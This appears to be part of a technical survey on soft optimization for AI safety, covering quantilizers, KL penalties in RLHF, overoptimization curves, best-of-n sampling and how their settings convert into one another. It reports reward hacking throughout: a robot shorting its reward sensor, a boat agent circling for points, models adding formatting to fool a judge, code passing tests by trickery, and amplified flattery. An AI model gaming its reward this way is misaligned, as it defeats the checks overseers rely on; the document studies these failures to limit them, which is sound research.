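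E[R] − k · maxₛ [d(s)/d₀(s)],

where R is the proxy reward and k is again the base policy's hidden expected cost. The largest ratio takes the place of 1/q. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 20% there, the ratio is at least 20, and with k = 0.005 the deduction is at least 0.1. The designers don't choose q at all, because the best ratio follows from k and the environment.

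Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows manageably with the number of states and actions. But the designers must know how the environment works, and the states must contain everything that matters for harm. In the share-trading example, each state would have to include the whole file. There are 2 to the power of a million possible files, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of states would be useless.

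### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold t, and stays there.

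To derive t, they assume that the agent can reach any state and remain in it, and that good states are plentiful: at most a tenth of states have a reward below 0.1, at most half have a reward below 0.5, and so on. At least a share 1 − t of states then passes the threshold. If a share f of all states is corrupt, and every corrupt state passes the threshold but is really worth nothing, the agent's expected true reward is still at least

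t · [1 − f/(1 − t)].

This is highest when t = 1 − √f. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent falls short of a perfectly informed one by at most 0.06 per step. The agent in effect samples from the top √f of states, so the right share grows with the square root of the expected trouble, as in the evenly spread example.

The experiment testing this idea used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Every other tile gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

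| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, t = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

For one corrupt tile in 25, the formula recommends a threshold of 0.8. Of the three thresholds, this one performed best when the grid had four goal tiles and worst when it had one or two. The formula relies on good states being plentiful, which they were not on this grid. Results also varied greatly between runs, because a quantilizer that commits to one tile is right or wrong for the rest of the run. The guarantee covers only the average result.

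Everitt and colleagues warn that if many policies lead to the same corrupt state, a quantilizer that samples from high-scoring policies may just be choosing among different ways to get there. Their more general agent therefore uses candidate policies that collect reward from different states, but they describe this agent as unsuitable for practical use.

Another example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilizer would probably need to give up about 20% of the observed reward to have many winning policies to choose from. This suggests a shortcut for designers who know what an honest success scores. They can place the cutoff just below that score.

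Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play. Each quantilizer kept the top share q of the recordings, ranked by proxy reward, and trained a neural network to imitate them. There were three games:

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. An agent that maximized the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
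- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- **Video Pinball.** The proxy was the game's own score, and the true objective subtracted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball there indefinitely.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but those with a larger q were not. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where hidden effects can't be positive, although the clearest success was in Hopper, where hidden effects can be positive.

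One likely reason is a shortage of data, which sets a practical lower limit on q. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper, so q = 0.01 left 38 to learn from. Video Pinball had only 380, so even q = 0.1 would have left 38. The bound also applies to an exact quantilizer, which a network trained on a few dozen games only approximates. Carey compared several values of q without deriving them from an estimate of k, so the experiments don't test the formula.

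### Deriving q from the accuracy of the proxy

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) objects to choosing q from a tolerance for harm, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen instead proposes measuring how accurate the proxy is on the base policy's behavior and setting q based on that accuracy.

The proxy here is a probability distribution over possible true values, and log loss measures its error by penalizing it for giving a low probability to what turns out to be true. The designers test the proxy on held-out examples to get an upper limit B on its average loss under the base policy. They then add a constant C to the loss so that it can't be negative. As with any non-negative cost, the average of this adjusted loss under the new policy is at most the limit under the base policy divided by q, or (B + C)/q. The designers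 consider every true objective compatible with this limit and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. They can use a smaller q if the proxy is more accurate.

The best policy is often a quantilizer, but not always. If the proxy is too noisy among the highest-scoring actions, the best policy excludes them along with the low-scoring ones. If the designers know only that the proxy is off by at most k on average, the best policy is always a quantilizer.

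This simpler measure makes it easy to work out how much data the designers need. Suppose they compare the proxy with careful human ratings of 1,000 actions from the base policy, on a scale of 0 to 1, and find an average gap of 0.005. Allowing for sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average below about 0.044 with 95% confidence. In the evenly spread example, using this upper bound instead of 0.005 raises q from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.70. With 100,000 ratings and the same average gap, q would fall to 0.13.

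This procedure is close to principled, since designers can carry out every step before the quantilizer runs. Its weak point is the assumption that true value always lies between 0 and 1. If the scale has to include a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the difference between a good and a poor ordinary result, all ordinary results fit within a thousandth of the scale. Even with 100,000 ratings, the allowance for sampling error would be nearly four times as large as the range of ordinary results. Designers could leave the catastrophe off the scale, but then the guarantee would not cover it.

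Gillen also proposes a way to avoid the problem of repeated decisions. The agent would generate a plan one action at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier actions, so that the whole plan follows the distribution of a single quantilizer. A commenter on the post doubted that plans often divide up so neatly. Another warned that people will always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more, because each small step seems to do little damage. Gillen replied that a q derived from theory should be slightly less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand.

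A third commenter argued that almost any method of restraint is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality matters only if designers face that problem. This applies to Taylor's result too, since a quantilizer is optimal for designers who know how much hidden harm the base policy causes on average but nothing else about where that harm lies. Designers who know more can do better.

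*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, a 2023 follow-up from a research program called AI Safety Camp, argues that an agent whose beliefs about the true objective are well calibrated should maximize expected utility, because those beliefs already account for the proxy's errors. In one example, the size of the error varied widely between actions, and very high proxy scores came mostly from large errors. Actions with modest scores had a much higher expected true value. A quantilizer with a small q would do badly there, because it samples only from the top of the ranking. But the report concludes that mistaken beliefs bring the original problem back, and designers who could be sure of an AI's beliefs about their objectives would have little need for a conservatism setting.

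### The limited-bits objection

According to one objection, a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a limited output. Imagine a fixed list of randomly chosen strategies. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top share q, so an optimizer can usually find such a strategy near the start of the list and identify it with about log₂(1/q) bits. That comes to 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 20 bits for q = one in a million. In the other direction, an optimizer that can output only n bits has about 2ⁿ strategies to choose from. Its favorite makes up roughly 1/2ⁿ of them, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q would score just as well. Since researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it an unsatisfactory way to control one, the objection concludes that quantilization fails too. (The same number of bits is also the quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy, which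 a later section uses to convert between the two settings.)

The argument holds for proxy reward but overlooks harm. It treats the base policy as a random choice among all possible strategies, with short ones more likely. Under that policy, a dangerous 20-bit command has a probability of about one in a million, and a quantilizer with q = one in a million might choose it every time. If the base policy instead imitates office workers who would never give that command, the quantilizer won't give it at any q, while an optimizer with 20 bits of output still could. The argument also treats a few extra bits as unimportant. Ten more bits barely lengthen a message, but they correspond to a q about 1,000 times smaller, which allows 1,000 times as much expected harm.

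## Setting the KL coefficient when training language models

Unlike a quantilizer, which discards every action below a cutoff, KL regularization keeps all of the base policy's actions and makes the high-reward ones more likely. It is the usual restraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the summarizer and InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026. Several leading developers have dropped the penalty in other kinds of training.

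### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

The system chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a)r(a) − β · Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

and these probabilities have to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. It handles the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown μ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

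r(a) − β(ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + μ = 0,

and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is therefore the base policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. An action that the base policy never takes still has a probability of zero.

Only differences in reward between replies affect the trained policy. If one reply scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose the reward model scores flattery one point above frankness for the chatbot whose base policy flatters users 10% of the time.

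| β | Flattering replies | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.0005 nats |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

Like an impact weight, the right β depends on the scale of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* therefore rescales the reward model so that its scores for the base policy's output have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A given β then has a similar meaning for different reward models, although one may still be much less accurate than another.

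The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough. The same paper computed the optimal policy for a reward known exactly, and found that its models were still well short of it after 2 million training samples. Longer training closed most of the gap. A model trained briefly with a small β can therefore stay closer to its base policy than one trained longer with a larger β.

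### The reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. It shows that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from that posterior. On this reading, a smaller β means trusting the reward more. In the flattery example, one point of reward counts as 2.7-to-1 evidence when β is 1 and about 22,000-to-1 evidence when β is 0.1.

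The way reward models are trained suggests 1 as a natural value for β. They usually learn from comparisons on the assumption that a one-point difference in score means people prefer the higher-scoring reply with odds of e to 1, or 73% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the original model's odds of giving the higher-scoring reply over the other by exactly that factor. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by e¹⁰, as if ten people had independently preferred the same reply. Developers mostly use coefficients of 0.1 or less, so unless they have rescaled the scores, they are treating the reward model as far more reliable than its own probabilities imply. They may have a good reason, since they want a chatbot to give the better reply nearly every time and not 73% of the time, but β then reflects that goal as well as their trust in the reward model.

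The KL penalty also keeps the output varied. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a perfect reward, a model trained with β = 0 would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the right β depended partly on how much of the task the reward left out. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

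It does identify one case that needs no coefficient. If a dialogue system must never swear, the posterior is the base policy with every reply that contains a curse word removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

### Controllers, fixed values and sweeps

Ziegler and colleagues, who wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

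eₜ = clip[(KLₜ − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2]

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ(1 + 0.1 · eₜ).

The first line computes the gap between the current divergence and the target, as a fraction of the target, and clips it to between −20% and 20%. The second line raises or lowers β by a tenth of that clipped percentage. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the model has reached 9. The divergence is 50% above the target, which is clipped to 20%, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stayed at 9 nats, β would double in 35 updates.

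The targets were 6 nats for making text more descriptive and 10 for making it more cheerful, in passages of 24 tokens (words or parts of words). For summaries, the team used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A controller makes runs comparable, but designers must then choose a target instead of a coefficient, and the paper does not derive its targets from any tolerance for harm. It does show that a larger divergence brought higher reward but less natural text.

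Controllers can also perform poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested one with a starting coefficient of 0.05, and the reward began to fall partway through training. The model had moved so far from its base policy that the penalty dominated the reward. The cap on each adjustment may contribute to such failures, because β can lag behind a model that is changing quickly.

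Developers have mostly gone back to small fixed values, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training language models. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used software library, removed its adaptive controller, and another codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Researchers usually find the fixed value with a sweep, trying several settings as InstructGPT's developers did. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried up to five coefficients between 0.03 and 0.15 when training Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions. Another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, compared each model's answers with reference answers. The best coefficient raised the win rate from 44% without a penalty to 53% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 22% to 28% for one with 1.5 billion.

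A sweep is fairly safe from overoptimization. Its evaluation is a proxy too, but choosing the best of five settings optimizes against it only slightly, whereas training optimizes heavily against the reward model. As with InstructGPT, though, the designers have to run the bad settings, and the harm has to show up in the evaluation.

### Overoptimization curves

If designers knew how the true score changes with KL divergence, they could compute when to stop optimizing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this relationship at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language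 model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favorite. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

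best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d).

The two fitted numbers are α and β in the paper but a and b here, because β already stands for the KL coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

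best-of-n: d = a/(2b)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(a/b − 1).

The shape of the curves also shows how precise designers need to be. The table gives the gold score as a percentage of its peak, with the base policy's score as zero.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 53% | 68% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
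| Ten times | −368% | −48% |

A KL budget within a factor of two of the peak loses little of the gain. A budget ten times too small loses up to half the gain, and one ten times too large loses more than all of it. These figures are extrapolations, and Gao and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold very close to the base policy. Still, the asymmetry matches the one for quantilizers, where underestimating hidden harm was much worse than overestimating it.

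Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, the reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. If the proxy differed from the true score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, though more slowly, instead of falling. Errors with heavier tails behave differently, as a later section explains.

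Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak was higher and came at a larger divergence. Because b changed smoothly with size, designers could fit the curve on small reward models and predict the peak for a bigger one. The size of the language model hardly mattered, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. More comparisons helped once there were about 2,000 of them, but the team found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap.

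The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a KL budget for one method may be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A target of 6 nats could be too loose for best-of-n and too tight for reinforcement learning.

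#### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. Adding one didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, but it raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. A larger coefficient just made the model stop diverging sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

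InstructGPT's better ratings with a small penalty are compatible with this finding. If training would otherwise continue past the peak, a penalty that halts the model near the peak improves the result. Stopping training near the peak would also improve it, so in that case β only sets the stopping point.

Collecting new data does more than either. Gao and colleagues consider training in k stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across the stages, the peak moves to k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence, and the gain at the peak is k times as large. They expect this to hold only up to some value of k.

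The curves come close to a principled calibration, since designers can fit them before training the final model. But to fit b, they need true scores from models optimized far enough for those scores to decline. The curves also omit the gap between what human raters approve and what designers want, because the gold model stood in for the raters. Raters have mistakenly approved, for example, a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

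#### Locating the peak from the base policy

HedgeTune, a method that Khalaf and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds the peak for best-of-n and similar methods that choose among finished replies. It relies on the fact that the effect of n on the choice is known exactly. Rank the base policy's replies by proxy score from 0 to 1, and let f(u) be the average true score of replies at rank u. The average true score of best-of-n is then

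∫ f(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du,

and designers can look for the n at which it stops rising.

Suppose that the top 1% of replies by proxy score are worthless tricks, with a true score of 0, and that every other reply's true score equals its proxy rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The average true score is 0.49 for a single reply, 0.81 when the proxy picks the best of 10 and 0.36 when it picks the best of 100. The average peaks at about 10 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.4 nats from the original model.

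Designers need true scores only for a sample of the base policy's replies, so they don't have to run an overoptimized model to find out when optimization starts to do harm. The same approach can work for β, because the optimal policy is also a known reweighting of those replies. However, the sample can miss rare tricks. If one reply in a million were a worthless trick, the best n would be about 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 rated replies would almost certainly contain no tricks. The largest n available would then look best, and at n = 1,000,000 the system would choose a trick 63% of the time.

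### Resetting the base policy

Some developers periodically replace the base policy with the current model and continue training, a technique called a reference reset. The penalty then measures distance from the latest reference and no longer from the original one. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β).

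This is the optimal policy for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would raise the chatbot's rate of flattery from 10% to 99.96%, as would one round at β = 0.1. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times. Judging a system's caution by its stated coefficient therefore also requires knowing the number of resets.

In practice, the two procedures give different results. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a large reward model's score as the true reward. They compared β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps with β = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps, when the two should match in theory, the proxy rewards were roughly equal but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference from 62% to 78%, even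 though the model without resets had a carefully tuned β. One of the four models they tested did not benefit from resets. Lowering β step by step, to β/2, β/3 and so on, helped somewhat, but less than resets did.

The team's explanation is that a model that trains for a long time in each round settles where small changes to it hardly affect the reward. Sharp peaks in the proxy reward tend to be errors, so the reward model is more accurate in these flatter regions, and the next round starts from there. With resets, models reached higher true scores at the same KL divergence, so the true score also depends on how the model was trained. This complicates the finding by Gao and colleagues that the true score depends only on KL divergence. A calibration based on the formula for the optimal policy can predict the proxy reward fairly well and still get the true reward wrong.

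### Training without a penalty

GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two openly released models from 2025, were trained without a KL penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on GLM-4.5's successor, describes removing the penalty from training on math, science and code "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 without a penalty or a reference policy. Lambert says the same of its predecessor, Kimi K2, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept the penalty. TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal that Lambert helped develop, also uses β = 0. A small penalty had made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward.

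One reason for the change is that these systems increasingly learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is correct or code passes its tests. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. If the reward is right, a penalty for diverging from the base policy mostly slows learning.

The other reason is stability. Developers often generate a model's attempts with one copy of the model and update another. The copies can disagree because they run on different software or because one is several updates behind, and training on mismatched data can make a model collapse. The problem grows with the length of the task. In TMax, training was stable on tasks with fewer than 5 turns and became less stable beyond 10. In reasoning training, GLM-5's developers therefore compare the two copies' probabilities for each token and ignore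 the token if one probability is more than twice the other.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its standard training method collapsed without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task. A penalty with β = 0.04 prevented the collapse, although it measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the data, not from an original base policy.

Such restraints limit how far a model moves in each update but not in total. If 20 updates each made a token 28% more likely, it would end up 139 times as likely as at the start. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β = 0 does not refer to the base model, so nothing in the objective keeps the model from forgetting what it knew. GLM-5's developers add a final training stage that recovers some of the skills lost in earlier stages.

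The safety worry is that developers will also drop the penalty where the reward is less reliable than it looks. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school math with either an exact rule that compared the model's answer with the correct one or a score from a small language model that could see the correct answer. They set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 without tuning it. The table shows the share of test questions the trained models answered correctly.

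| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty was useless or harmful with the exact rule, but when the judge supplied the reward, the larger model became far worse than before training unless it had a penalty. Models trained without one learned to add extra brackets and formatting tags that confused the judge, and their scores rose as their accuracy fell. This happened even though the judge only had to compare each answer with the correct one, which makes its reward about as close to a checkable one as a judged reward can get.

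These results also show that there are alternatives to a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues got 67.8% from the larger model, with the same judge, by penalizing how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. But that penalty also has a strength to set, which they had to tune in their work with reward models.

### How far training drifts without a penalty

One reply to the safety worry is that reinforcement learning stays close to the base policy even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. They compared the results with models trained to imitate correct answers. When both were equally good at the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

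They argue that this is because reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens things it already does. Imitation can pull it toward answers it would never have written. Reinforcement learning tends to find a policy close to the base policy among the many that solve a task.

How close a policy that always succeeds can stay to the base policy depends on how often the base policy already succeeds. If the base policy passes a check with probability p, the nearest policy that always passes is the base policy with the failures removed, at a KL divergence of ln(1/p). For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, that is 1.6 nats. The optimal policy also approaches this one as β approaches zero, since every passing reply has the same reward. When β is exactly zero, this policy and one that repeats a single memorized solution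 score equally on the objective. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that training tends toward the one closer to the base policy.

They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They calculated it with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual penalty. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier, the figure Lambert cites, but 71% for language models. It is still useful because developers can measure it during training without testing every old skill.

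This tendency is a weak substitute for a conservatism setting, though. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning drifts less than imitation, but they don't show that it drifts little enough to be safe. Gao and colleagues also used on-policy training, mostly without a penalty, and their models moved past the peak and lost true reward, as did the model that fell to 1.9% in math. Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost abilities, and a model can keep all its abilities while learning to cheat. Designers also can't adjust the tendency if it proves too weak.

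Staying close to the base policy doesn't help much if the base policy already cheats. Suppose it solves a programming task properly 0.5% of the time and passes the tests with a trick 1% of the time. The nearest policy that always passes uses the trick in two-thirds of its attempts. A KL penalty would not change this two-to-one ratio, because both kinds of reply get the same reward. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 1, the penalty would limit the trick to 2.6% of attempts, but it would also limit proper solutions to 1.3%.

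## How quantile sizes, KL budgets and penalty weights convert into one another

A quantile size of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1 are unrelated settings, so designers need to compare them by measuring the resulting policies. One useful measure is the largest density ratio between the new policy and the base policy, which limits how much the new policy can multiply the base policy's expected harm. For a quantilizer, that limit is 1/q. Another is the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy and therefore never exceeds the logarithm of the largest ratio.

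### Formulas for each method

**Quantilization.** Every action that a q-quantilizer takes is 1/q times as likely as before, so its largest density ratio is 1/q and its KL divergence is ln(1/q). (If an action straddles the cutoff, the divergence is slightly lower.)

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) study the same policy under the name "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. A language model keeps writing replies until one scores above a threshold. If the base policy clears the threshold with probability q, the resulting policy is a q-quantilizer and needs 1/q attempts on average. The paper also shows how to measure the KL divergence, ln(1/q), without knowing q. It equals the average over many runs of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of the first successful attempt in each run.

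**Best-of-n sampling.** As in the formula for HedgeTune, let u be a reply's rank from 0 to 1 by proxy score. If ties are negligible, picking the best of n replies makes a reply at rank u

n · uⁿ⁻¹

times as likely as before, so the largest density ratio is n. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model has so many possible replies that n samples rarely include the same one twice.

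The best-of-n formula can be far off when there are few possible replies. Suppose the chatbot's base policy flatters users 10% of the time and the proxy prefers flattery. The best of 7 replies is then flattering 52% of the time. The true divergence is 0.56 nats, but the formula gives 1.09. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" even with about 20 samples. The error is at least on the cautious side, because the formula overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the base policy.

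Under KL regularization with penalty weight β, the optimal policy makes an action with reward r exp(r/β)/Z times as likely as the base policy does. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy, so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. If the rewards span a range R, the largest density ratio is therefore at most exp(R/β). This bound is often very loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the ratio gets close to that only if the base policy almost always gets the lowest reward.

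A result in *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) implies that the KL divergence is at most R²/(2β²). This bound is more useful when β is large. For R = 1 and β = 1, it limits the divergence to 0.5 nats for any base policy and rewards.

### Three policies with the same cap

In the earlier example, the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer has a mean reward of 0.95. The best of 10 samples has an expected reward of 10/11. For a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the normalizing constant Z is 0.1 · (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 2,203, so the best action becomes 22,026/2,203 ≈ 10 times as likely as under the base policy. All three policies have a largest density ratio of 10. In the last two rows of the table, the quantilizer and best-of-n sampling are set so that their KL divergence is close to that of the KL-penalized policy.

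| Policy | Largest density ratio | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| Best-of-9 | 9 | 0.900 | 1.31 |
| 0.272-quantilizer | 3.7 | 0.864 | 1.30 |

The quantilizer has the highest mean reward of any policy under a given density cap, for the reason given with Taylor's bound. The KL-penalized policy has the highest mean reward of any policy with the same or lower KL divergence, because it maximizes E[r] − β · KL, and a policy with a higher mean reward and no more divergence would have a higher value of that objective.

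Best-of-n comes very close to the KL penalty here. Beirami and colleagues found the same in their examples, where both methods did better than rewind-and-repeat at equal divergence. They measured success by win rate, the probability that a reply outscores one from the base policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate but not for expected reward. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of replies, so it makes the same choice whether the top reply is slightly or vastly better than the next.

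The right comparison depends on what designers want to protect. If they fear harm that could lie anywhere among the base policy's actions, they should compare policies with equal density caps, and the quantilizer then gets the higher mean reward. Beirami and colleagues care about KL divergence because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept its general abilities. The quantilizer also uses compute more efficiently, since it needs 10 attempts on average for a mean reward of 0.95, while best-of-10 always uses 10 and gets 0.909. But using the quantilizer requires knowing in advance what score marks the top tenth.

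Two policies at the same distance from the base policy can still behave very differently. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are frank and have a reward of 1, 9% are clumsy flattery with a reward of 0, and 1% are skillful flattery with a reward of 5. If the chatbot gives the best of 2 replies, only 2.8% of its answers are flattering. A KL penalty with β = 2.2 produces about the same divergence, 0.07 nats, but about 12% of answers are flattering, compared with 10% under the base policy. Both methods favor the skillful replies because they have the highest reward, but only the KL penalty takes into account how much higher it is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes in general terms how a few replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction in which a behavior changes as β falls under a KL penalty.

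#### Combining a cap with a penalty

Designers can also set n and β together. In soft best-of-n sampling, the model generates n replies and one is picked at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, the result approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Choosing among n replies from the base policy can make a reply at most n times as likely, however the choice is made, so n caps the density ratio whatever the rewards.

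Liu and colleagues propose a version that gets close to the KL-penalized policy with fewer samples. It adds a random number to each reply's r/β and picks the reply with the highest total. In an example with three possible replies, β = 0.5 and n = 10, its reward fell short of the KL-penalized policy's by 4%, compared with 17% for the earlier method. They warn that getting close to this policy with fewer samples may make overoptimization worse, because the policy depends on the proxy reward.

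### Conversions that need the reward distribution

Designers can convert q or n into a density cap without knowing anything about the rewards. To convert β into a density ratio or a divergence, they need to know how the base policy's rewards are distributed, and the answer can vary enormously. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate β that matches best-of-n under strong assumptions. Its main term is

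σ/√(2 ln n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For n = 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.29, the full formula gives a β of about 0.09. Rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 have that same standard deviation, but for them the matching β is about 0.001. Even rewards stop at 1, so the last gains are tiny and only a very small β makes them worth pursuing. The approximation suits bell-shaped rewards, which have a tail of ever higher scores.

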